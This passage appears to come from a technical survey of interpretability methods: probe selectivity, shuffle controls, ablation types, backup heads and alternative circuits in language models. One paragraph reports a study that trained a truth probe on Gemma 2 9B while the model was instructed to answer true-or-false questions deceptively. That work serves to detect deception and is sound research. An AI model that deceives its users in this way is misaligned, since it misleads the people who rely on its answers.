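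Features found by sparse autoencoders should also be compared with features from untrained networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights received, in many settings, interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a selected feature reflects something the model learned.

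### Control tasks and selectivity

A random network still passes on information about its input, so this control can be hard to interpret. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained linear probes to tag parts of speech from the second layer of the language model ELMo and from an untrained network that received the same word vectors. The probes scored 96.6 and 96.3 per cent respectively. As with BERT, recognising a word is often enough to tag it, and words are easy to recognise in the untrained network, so the similar scores do not necessarily mean that the trained layer learned almost nothing about grammar.

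Hewitt and Liang therefore made a control task that a probe can solve only by memorising a tag for each word. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in the real data. If "dog" draws the tag for verbs, it is a verb in every sentence. The probe then trains on these labels, and its selectivity is

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

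A perfect score on the control task is impossible, because some test words never appear in training. If 95 per cent did appear and the probe guessed the rest correctly a tenth of the time, its limit would be 95.5 per cent. The results were:

| Features | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
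| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The two probes on the first layer are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise almost any tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The last two rows resolve the earlier puzzle, because the second layer matches the untrained network on real tags even though words are harder to memorise from it. The probe must therefore be using something else that ELMo learned.

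Smaller probes were usually more selective. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. This favours small readouts, but selecting their features also adds capacity. The choice of 20 features from 5,000 can store about 185 bits, even before any weights are fitted. The analyst should therefore repeat the selection on the control task, not just refit the weights on the features chosen for the real task.

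*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task differs in kind from the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control task, which is therefore best solved by memorising each word's tag. Subtracting one accuracy from the other then doesn't isolate what the network knows. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that obtains tags through a prompt. It scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, which made it look the least selective of the probes tested, but the comparison with random networks suggested the opposite. The network's features identify words, so success on random tags doesn't come from the probe alone. Selectivity is most useful for comparing readouts on the same features. A low value means that high accuracy needs another explanation, but the property may still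 be present.

### Shuffling the target before selection

The control task assigns each word one random label and keeps it wherever the word appears. A permutation test instead shuffles the target values among the inputs, which destroys any relation between features and target. It measures how high a score the procedure can reach by chance, but only if the values are shuffled before the subset is selected.

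Suppose an analyst has 100 inputs and 5,000 features that have nothing to do with the target. By chance, the ten best features will each correlate with the target at about 0.33, and a readout fitted to all ten will correlate with it at about 0.74 on the same inputs. If the analyst shuffles the target and searches all 5,000 features again, the new readout will also reach about 0.74, which shows that the original score was due to chance. If the analyst instead keeps the original ten features and refits only the readout to the shuffled target, the correlation will fall to about 0.32, and the original 0.74 will wrongly look like strong evidence.

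Each shuffled run has to repeat every step that used the target: selecting features, setting the penalty, choosing the size and fitting the readout. If 3 of 199 shuffled runs match the real score, the probability of this result by chance is (1 + 3)/(1 + 199), or 2 per cent. When each search is slow, 19 shuffles can reach 5 per cent, provided none matches the real score.

The shuffle should also preserve any structure that could produce a good score for an uninteresting reason. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The study therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis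 beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. However, the control probes reused the penalty chosen for the real labels, so the study did not repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels.

| Control | Question it answers | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets of the same size, from the same layers | Does it matter which features the analyst keeps? | Many random subsets score as well as the chosen one |
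| The same search on an untrained network | Did pretraining contribute to the result? | The untrained network scores nearly as well at the same size |
| Control task with a random label for each word | Could the readout have memorised the answers? | Accuracy on the random labels is close to accuracy on the real ones |
| Shuffled target, with the whole selection repeated | Could the search have found this score by luck? | Shuffled runs often reach the real score |

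## Testing whether the network uses the selected features

A subset can pass all of these controls even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose two hidden neurons both have the value *u*, and the output is 3 times the first neuron plus 0 times the second. A readout for *u* works equally well with either neuron, so a selection method may return the second one, even though changing it has no effect on the output. Since an accurate readout shows only that the features carry information about the target, the analyst has to change the features and see whether the output changes to show that the network relies on them.

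Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer to compute the remainder when *a*² + *b* is divided by 113. The task requires *a*² but not *b*², yet a linear probe recovered *b*² from the activations with 100 per cent accuracy. The activations identify *b*, and each *b* has only one square, so the probe can learn to map *b* to *b*². Interventions on the activations confirmed that the network never used *b*².

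A common check is to erase everything a linear probe could use to recover a property and then measure the network's accuracy. Here, the check wrongly suggested that the network uses *b*². Accuracy fell because erasing *b*² also removed information about *b*, which the network needs.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image transformer that counts objects and found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what the network uses. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the count from an image patch containing an object with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations with those from a picture with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the patches predicted the count poorly, yet the same replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2. Possibly the network is still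 collecting information from the patches in the middle layers and has finished by the last ones. Selecting features by probe accuracy would have favoured the last layers, where the object patches no longer affected the answer.

### Separating the probe from the ranking

Researchers often train a probe, use it to rank the neurons, and then judge the ranking by how well the same probe performs on the top *k* neurons. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) points out that a high score may come from a good ranking or from a good probe. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by pairing one method's probe with another method's ranking.

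They used a multilingual version of BERT and grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in nine languages. With three layers of 768 neurons each, this gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer. They compared three rankings:

- Linear ranks neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe.
- Gaussian adds one neuron at a time, choosing whichever most improves a probe that assumes normally distributed activations.
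- Probeless uses no probe. It computes a neuron's mean activation for each value of the property and adds up the differences. A neuron that averages 0.2 on past-tense words and 0.9 on present-tense words scores 0.7.

They ran the linear and Gaussian probes on each ranking, its reverse, and a random order. In almost half of the combinations, top-ranked neurons gave higher accuracy than random ones, and random ones gave higher accuracy than bottom-ranked ones, whichever probe they used. In the rest, the probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the linear probe was with its own top-ranked neurons. In other cases, the linear probe beat the Gaussian probe in the same way.

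The Gaussian probe had lower selectivity, so some of its success, especially on parts of speech, may come from memorising words. It also sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common label when the activations were not normally distributed. A fair comparison of rankings therefore needs the same probe for each. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the Gaussian ranking was best for small subsets, even with the linear probe, and the Linear ranking was better for large ones.

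Next they changed the top-ranked neurons and let the model predict words from the altered activations. Setting neurons to zero revealed little. In layer 2, about 400 of the 768 could go without any effect, and zeroing 80 to 90 per cent mostly produced meaningless punctuation. They therefore shifted each selected neuron towards another value of the property:

new *a*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + αᵢ × (mean of *a*ᵢ for the new value − mean for the old value).

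The factor αᵢ was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell towards 0 down the ranking. If the neurons control tense, "makes" should become "made" rather than "prepared". The table gives the share of words in layer 2 that changed only in the intended property, at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets:

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
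|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian ranking, which was best for small probes, did worst in these tests. Probeless usually trailed in the probing tests but was best in most of these. In XLM-R, a second multilingual model, Linear and Probeless did about equally well, and Gaussian was again behind.

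However, the test favours Probeless. It shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its means, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference, so the top Probeless neurons receive the largest shifts. Linear may benefit too, since the neurons it selects usually overlap more with Probeless's than Gaussian's do. The shifts are also very large. With a factor of 8, the neuron with means of 0.2 and 0.9 would move by 5.6.

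Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, avoided this problem by deleting features instead of shifting them. They studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how closely each matched the probe's weights, and then by how strongly the model's preference for "True" responded to small changes in the feature. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers. Deleting 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6 per cent, and deleting random features changed 1 per cent. The three sets had the same order of effect on statements not used in the ranking.

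Ranking by probe weight also does not account for how active a feature is. Tiwari and colleagues instead selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, and deleting them changed 17.6 per cent of the answers. A probe can therefore help find features the model uses, but picking the features with the largest weights is a poor way to do so.

### Keeping only the subset and deleting only the subset

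When the target is the network's own output, the analyst can run two tests. The keep-only test ablates everything outside the subset to see whether the subset is sufficient. The delete-only test ablates the subset to see whether the rest of the network can manage without it. Passing one test doesn't imply passing the other, so there are four possible outcomes. The last column gives a simple case for each, where the subset contains only component A:

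| Keep only the subset | Delete only the subset | Meaning | Simple case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output survives | Output fails | The subset is enough, and the rest can't replace it | The output copies A |
| Output survives | Output survives | The subset is enough, but so is the rest | The output is on if A or B is on |
| Output fails | Output fails | The network needs the subset together with something else | The output is on if A and B are both on |
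| Output fails | Output survives | There is no evidence that the network uses the subset | The output ignores A |

The last outcome doesn't prove that the network ignores the subset. Suppose the output is on when at least two of three components are on. No component is enough alone, and deleting any one does no harm, but the network uses all three. Deleting them in pairs would reveal this.

Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse circuits had the first outcome. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives an example of the second from a study of language models on low-resource languages. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters kept 69.9 per cent of its full accuracy when every attention head was set to zero except those with relevance scores near zero. Deleting only those heads reduced accuracy by just 5.6 per cent. The high accuracy with only these heads may be due to redundancy, or to the removal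 of other heads that had been interfering.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes another test of sufficiency. The analyst runs the network on an altered prompt, copies in the subset's values from the original prompt, and checks whether the original answer returns. This test is easier to pass than the keep-only test. Suppose a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using an attention head to copy "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Copying in the neuron's original value restores the answer because that value already reflects the head's output. Keeping only the neuron would lose the answer because the head would be ablated. The copying test can therefore find a place the information passes through without finding everything needed to produce it.

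The delete-only test needs a control, since removing any large part of a network may make it perform worse. Lepori and colleagues trained masks to find neurons in GPT-2 small whose combined output separates singular from plural subjects. Deleting the neurons they found in the sixth layer's attention block made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while deleting random sets of the same size did not. The masks were not trained to make the model's answers worse, so this is independent evidence that the model uses these neurons.

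Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure necessity relative to such a control:

(accuracy after deleting a random set − accuracy after deleting the circuit) / full accuracy.

If the full model scores 80 per cent, deleting the circuit leaves 20 and deleting a matched random set leaves 60, necessity is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5. Across five models and six tasks, most circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks had clearly positive necessity. But deleting another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as deleting the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points for circuits from one gradient-based method and 5.4 for those from another. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, which the model apparently needs for many tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Analysts should therefore also test whether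 deleting a subset harms other tasks before claiming that it serves only one.

### How backup components hide a necessary part

Backup heads can make GPT-2 small's primary heads look unimportant in the delete-only test, just as they did with a scoring method. In the task with Mary and John, the model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that deleting the three primary heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting both groups together does 1.9 times the combined damage of deleting each separately.

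To find backups, they delete the known primary components and then measure how much more each other component matters:

effect of deleting it after the primaries are gone − effect of deleting it from the intact network.

On GPT-2 small, this score ranked the documented backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.941. The best method that used only the intact network reached 0.665. When Gong and colleagues instead began by removing three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the result depended on removing the right primary heads. An analyst therefore has to know the primary heads before using this method to look for their backups.

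Compensation is usually only partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier study in which it made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, leaving a visible effect. Backup components account for only some of the compensation. In GPT-2 XL with ten heads deleted, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes 0.51 of the 0.97 points of recovery to increased contributions from other components. The rest came from the weakening of heads that normally suppress copying and from the final rescaling of activations. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) also found compensation in an image network, where it depended on what the deleted block had computed and not only on the size of the change.

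Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components do not switch on in response to damage. In their account, a later component's contribution follows a straight line,

contribution = *c* + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the signal from the earlier component. It is 1 normally and 0 once an ablation has removed the signal. If *c* is 3 and γ is −3, the later component contributes nothing in the intact network and 3 after the deletion, so it looks like a dormant backup. The difference appears at half strength. This component would contribute 1.5, while one that switches on only when the signal is lost would still contribute nothing.

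Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models by varying the signal's strength in steps. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative slope. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at other strengths fairly well. On a task with names in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. If this account holds more widely, backups are part of the normal computation, and an analyst could find them by weakening a signal slightly instead of deleting it. Under either account, a small effect after a deletion doesn't show that the deleted part was unimportant.

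### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Both tests also depend on what replaces the ablated values. In the earlier example, a unit doubles a feature and subtracts 10. If the feature is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, the unit outputs −2 or 2. Resampling ablation replaces the feature with its value on a randomly chosen input.

| Replacement | Unit's output | Average squared change in output |
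|---|---|---|
| Zero | Always −10 | 104 |
| The mean, 5 | Always 0 | 4 |
| Value on a random input | −2 or 2 | 8 |

All three methods remove the same information, but zeroing changes the output far more. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain that an ablation can do damage both by deleting information and by inserting false information. To reduce the second effect, they search for the constant that does the least damage. On the task with Mary and John, for the median component, this constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as the mean. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from the values they inserted. But fitting constants for many components at once is also training, so the result needs the same controls as a learned mask.

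Replacing a feature with its mean can mislead when the feature never takes that value. Suppose a feature is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, and the next unit outputs its absolute value. Setting the feature to its mean of 0 changes that unit's output from 1 to 0. Resampling the feature correctly leaves the output at 1, but it can still create combinations that never occur naturally, such as one feature that indicates a cat beside others that indicate a car.

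Resampling also lets the analyst choose which information to remove. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing activations for "The Colosseum is in" with those for "The Louvre is in". This changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question the same, so the test won't detect components that process only the language or the type of question.

Zero and mean ablation give similar results when a feature's mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two on neurons selected for grammatical tasks. In five language models with means near zero, the drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the means were often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

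The choice of ablation method also affects the size of the smallest sufficient subset, because the keep-only test ablates everything outside the subset. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation to maintain good performance. A closed gate in a learned mask normally multiplies by zero, but *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) modifies subnetwork probing so that a closed gate supplies the activation from an altered prompt.

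### Neurons that matter but do not carry the answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much this choice can change a conclusion. In the first study, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and measured the margin between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers, mainly by how much zeroing them reduced this margin.

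Zeroing all 12 neurons reduced the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 also reduced the margin on rephrased questions, and reduced it by 24 per cent on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the model uses these neurons to answer.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions. The margin changed by 1 per cent or less, even when the other question's correct answer was the opposite option. Using their mean activations on other questions also made almost no difference.

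The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their mean on other questions by only 0.12. Setting them to zero therefore changed them by about 20 times their normal variation. The model needed this nearly constant input, much as a readout needs its intercept, but the input carried little or no information about which city was correct.

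This is the reverse of the *b*² example, where the activations carried information that the network did not use. A method that selects features for a readout would probably not select Yavuz's neurons, because a nearly constant feature can't explain much variation in the target. Selecting by zero ablation favours such neurons if their constant value is large.

The neurons might still carry information that all the questions share, such as the fact that the prompt offers two options. Testing this would require replacement values from a different kind of prompt, because values from other capital questions would carry the same information. The result also comes from one small model, and Yavuz changed activations only at the last token, so it doesn't mean that selected neurons generally lack information specific to a question. In Yavuz's second study, on questions that require two facts, replacing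 the selected neurons' values with those from other questions did disrupt the answers.

### When the target lies outside the network

As with the macaque model, deleting a feature of the backbone changes only the prediction of a brain response or a person's judgement. To test the brain or the person, the experimenter needs new inputs for which the pruned model makes a clear prediction. Suppose one small readout predicts a neuron's response from how curved an object is, and another predicts it from whether the object is alive. Both may do equally well on ordinary photographs, where living things tend to have more curves. A smooth pebble and a spiky insect would separate them, because the first readout predicts a stronger response to the pebble and the second to the insect. The experimenter can show both pictures and record the response, as Lappe and colleagues did with images selected using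 their models.

The new pictures should differ as little as possible except in curvature. A pebble and an insect also differ in colour and texture, so the experimenter could instead make several versions of the same object that vary only in curvature. If the response changes as predicted, then curvature affects it; otherwise, the readout was probably relying on a correlation in the original photographs.

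## Looking for other subsets that do as well

Even if a subset beats random subsets and passes every intervention test, a different subset of the same network may do equally well. A search that returns only one subset can't reveal this. The toy-train problem, which had two separate solutions, is an example.

### Why there are often several sufficient subsets

Redundant features increase the number of sufficient subsets. If a sufficient subset has ten features and the layer contains a near-copy of each, the analyst can use either the original or the copy of each feature. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets that do about equally well.

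A loose tolerance has the same effect. Suppose 12 unrelated features each explain a twelfth of the target's variance. Explaining all of it takes all 12, so there is one solution. If the analyst accepts 75 per cent, any nine features are enough, which allows 220 subsets, and any two of these share at least six features. If the analyst accepts 50 per cent, any six are enough, which allows 924 subsets, and the six features left out of any one subset form another solution.

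Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, add a counting argument. If an output is roughly a sum of contributions from many parts, there are far more subsets than distinguishable sums. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of twenty contributions. If the sums lie between 0 and 10 and differences below 0.01 don't affect the answer, there are only about 1,000 distinguishable sums, so an average of about 185 subsets produce each one. The paper proves that circuits with little overlap exist when a network is approximately linear and its answers have some margin for error. The argument weakens as the number of test inputs grows, because two subsets whose sums agree on one input may disagree on another.

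Search methods can also stop too early. Hadad and colleagues use their exclusive-or example to distinguish four grades of smallness. The full example has six components, and the output should again equal *b*. One component carries *b*, two carry *a*, two carry *a* ⊕ *b* (the exclusive or of both inputs), and the last is always 0.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one member whose removal breaks the circuit | *b*, *a*, *a*, *a* ⊕ *b*, *a* ⊕ *b* |
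| Locally minimal | Removing any single member breaks it | *b*, *a*, *a* |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any member or group of members breaks it | *a*, *a* ⊕ *b* |
| Cardinally minimal (the minimum) | No smaller circuit works | *b* |

The subset-minimal circuit in the table shares no components with the minimum circuit, so pruning either one further would never produce the other.

Hadad and colleagues prove that trying to remove each part once yields a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Networks with fixed weights generally don't meet this condition. Even when they do, the circuit can be larger than the smallest one that works, as with backward elimination in the three-feature example.

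### How hard it is to find the minimum

Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small sufficient circuit is NP-hard and that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, approximate answers are no easier to find. No fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or one arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder than finding one that matches it on a single input. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so an analyst usually can't find out how many alternatives a search has missed.

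Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find, at least for a single input. The analyst lists the neurons in any order and tests circuits that keep only the first k. Keeping all of them works and keeping none fails, so for some k, removing the kth neuron turns success into failure. A binary search finds such a k by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the range that contains a change. For the 4,224 feature maps in VGG-16, 13 tests are enough. The resulting circuit has one member whose removal is known to break it, but many of the others may be superfluous.

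These are worst-case results, so trained networks could be easier. Adolfi and colleagues doubt it because existing search methods give variable results in practice.

Although the minimum is hard to find, one can sometimes prove a lower bound on its size. Hadad and colleagues do this with blocking sets, groups of parts whose removal leaves no working circuit. Every sufficient circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so the minimum is at least as large as the smallest collection that includes a member of every known blocking set. This bound again holds only if adding parts never breaks a working circuit.

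In the earlier example, *x*₁ = *u*, *x*₂ = *v*, *x*₃ = *u* + *v*, and the target is *u* + *v*. Removing *x*₁ and *x*₃ leaves only *v*, and removing *x*₂ and *x*₃ leaves only *u*, so both pairs are blocking sets. The smallest set containing a member of each pair is {*x*₃}. It is also sufficient, so it is the smallest sufficient subset. If it were not sufficient, the analyst would look for more blocking sets and try again.

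Hadad and colleagues applied this to small image networks, considering blocking sets of up to three parts. Some of the circuits they found by removing one part at a time were exactly as small as the bound, so no smaller circuit could exist. The tests are slow because they use a verifier, a program that proves that a circuit stays close to the full network throughout a range of inputs. On a network that reads digits, a search using the verifier took about ten minutes per circuit. A search that checked only sample inputs took a third of a second, but only 19 per cent of its circuits stayed close to the full network throughout the range.

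### Ways to search for alternatives

The easiest way to look for alternatives is to repeat the search after changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, the half of the data used for selection, or the order in which the method considers candidates. Chen and colleagues did this with ACDC, a widely used method that removes the connections between a network's components one at a time. Using GPT-2 and the task with Mary and John, they changed only the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 appeared in all of them.

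Repeated runs may keep returning the same kind of solution, so the analyst can also forbid the chosen features and search again. In the example above, forbidding *x*₃ leads to {*x*₁, *x*₂}. But forbidding the whole subset finds only alternatives that share no features with it. If the target also includes *t*, which only a fourth feature carries, the smallest subset is {*x*₃, *t*}, and forbidding both features leaves no solution. Forbidding one feature at a time shows that *x*₃ is replaceable and *t* is not, but this takes 20 more searches for a subset of 20 features.

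A softer method is to charge extra for features that an earlier solution used. Chen and colleagues add such a charge to the loss of DiscoGP, using only its gates for connections. Their search minimises

task error + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap,

where

overlap = (sum of *p*ₑ over connections *e* in the earlier circuit) / (number of connections in the network).

Here *p*ₑ measures how far the gate on connection *e* is open, from 0 to 1. The sparsity term is the same sum taken over all connections, so if λ₁ and λ₃ are equal, the penalty for reusing a connection is twice the penalty for using a new one. Completeness is DiscoGP's requirement that the rest of the network fail at the task. Unlike forbidding reuse, this method can still reuse a connection if no alternative works.

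When there are few candidates, the analyst can test every subset. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 with small networks trained on logical functions. They tried two approaches, finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Both produced several valid explanations, and the number rose steeply with the size of the network. A network could contain several circuits that made no errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

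### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

With the overlap penalty, Chen and colleagues found two circuits in GPT-2, A and B, that each chose the right name on every test sentence with Mary and John when all other connections were set to zero. Of the network's roughly 32,500 connections, A uses 1,158 and B uses 1,289. They share 96, which is 4.1 per cent of the connections that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46, though Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent, and each circuit was at least 91 per cent accurate.

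Removing A from the full model reduced accuracy to 46 per cent, about the level of guessing between two names. This doesn't establish that A is necessary, because B works alone and 93 per cent of it remains after the removal. Either the missing 7 per cent of B is essential, or the connections outside both circuits interfere when A is gone. The fall in accuracy is also not independent evidence, because the completeness term trained A to produce it.

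Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches per task. With only the random starting values changed, the circuits for the names task averaged 987 connections, of which 20 appeared in every circuit. With the overlap penalty, they averaged 929, of which 11 appeared in every circuit. If the circuits were random, practically no connection would appear in all 20. The 11 shared connections chose the right name more than 90 per cent of the time with everything else set to zero, so they are a small circuit in their own right, although Chen and colleagues regard the common part as negligible.

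They tried combinations of these 11 and found a circuit of three connections that is 86.7 per cent accurate. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to a late attention head, then to the output. The circuit supplies the content that the head copies, but not the signals the head normally uses to choose which words to copy. It may therefore find the answer by a cruder method than the full model does, perhaps by relying on the fact that John occurs twice in the sentence and Mary only once.

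Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, so none is necessary on its own, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. As a group, the three seem necessary for the whole task, because when Chen and colleagues forbade all of them, their search no longer found a circuit with over 80 per cent accuracy. But when the researchers split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each group that didn't use any of the three.

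A more demanding target leaves fewer alternatives. Chen and colleagues also tried Edge Pruning, another method that learns a gate for each connection. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34 per cent when they had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. An analyst who finds many alternatives can therefore use a more demanding target and see how many remain.

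Chen and colleagues argue that circuits such as A and B are both at work whenever the model does the task, unlike backup heads that take over after damage, but their experiments don't establish this. All the connections are active in the intact model, but a circuit that solves the task when all other connections are set to zero may contribute something different when they are active. Each search also trains about 32,500 gates, so, as with any learned mask, the result needs a control on an untrained network.

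### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

The second study considered only 12 neurons at a time, so Yavuz could test every subset of them. Each question required two facts. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the model needs to know that the main character is Simba and that Scar killed his father. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer, such as who the main character is. The answer counted as flipped if the model then scored the intermediate answer above the correct one, in this case Simba above Scar. Replacing 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

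Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons flip the answer | Smallest subset that flips it | Questions where two subsets with no shared neuron each flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely needed, and separate subsets could often flip the same answer. Such subsets turned up mostly when the model had low confidence in the right answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer originally led by less than 4 points, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by 4 or more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation on new questions.

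This pattern could arise simply because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and there are many ways to choose two separate groups of five. If the lead is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six. The real effects were close to additive, although the neurons' combined effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Whether a group looks unique can depend on the model's confidence as much as on the neurons.

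The experiment identifies subsets that can overturn the answer Scar when disrupted, but it doesn't show that those subsets can produce the answer. Disrupting either of the two groups is enough to overturn it, so the original answer probably depends on both. If the model had two independent ways of reaching Scar, disrupting one would leave the other to supply the answer.

The search was exhaustive only within the 12 chosen neurons, so a smaller group outside them could also flip the answer. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the model's scores and did not check the text the model would write.

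### Filters that are always useful but not needed

Repeated searches also show which features are chosen most consistently, but consistency doesn't make a feature necessary. *Object recognition in primates* (Quaia and Krauzlis, 2024) tested whether simple filters could distinguish faces from other objects. The model has 7,088 fixed filters, each responding to stripes of a particular width and direction at a particular place, much as cells in the first visual area do. A linear readout adds up the filters' outputs. Quaia and Krauzlis trained the readout 100 times, each time on a random half of the pictures, and tested it on the other half.

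They then looked for filters whose weights had the same sign in nearly every run. Of the 7,088 filters, 1,686 had the same sign in at least 90 of the 100 runs, 1,162 in at least 95, 612 in at least 99, and 406 in all 100. With only those 406, about 6 per cent of the total, the model did as well as with all the filters, which is the usual standard for a successful selection.

Removing the 1,686 consistent filters lowered performance only slightly, so the remaining filters could evidently make up for most of the loss.

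The procedure itself produces some of the consistency, since any two random halves share about half their pictures. The 100 runs together also used every picture to choose the filters, including those in the test halves, and this may slightly favour the chosen filters. Neither problem explains why the model does so well without those filters.

### Whether different subsets carry out one computation

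Two subsets can look different without working differently, for example when the comparison counts shared connections rather than shared components. Suppose four early components each send their output to four later ones, which makes 16 connections. Two circuits could each use a different eight of these connections, and so have no overlap, while both run through all eight components. Chen and colleagues compared connections, so the low overlap they found doesn't show that the circuits use different attention heads or MLP blocks.

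Bayat Makou and colleagues tested more directly whether structural differences matter. In their main task, a language model reads a random sequence of words such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and must then predict D. They drew the words from four frequency ranges, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition with a natural mixture. They used ACDC to find three circuits for each condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

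The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), two circuits for the same range of frequencies overlapped by 39 per cent on average, and two for different conditions by 37 per cent. Low-frequency circuits were larger in four of the five models. This could mean that the models process rare and common words differently.

To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the connections that all five conditions shared. They added the connections found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved on each kind of word. Their measure is

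transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the condition itself.

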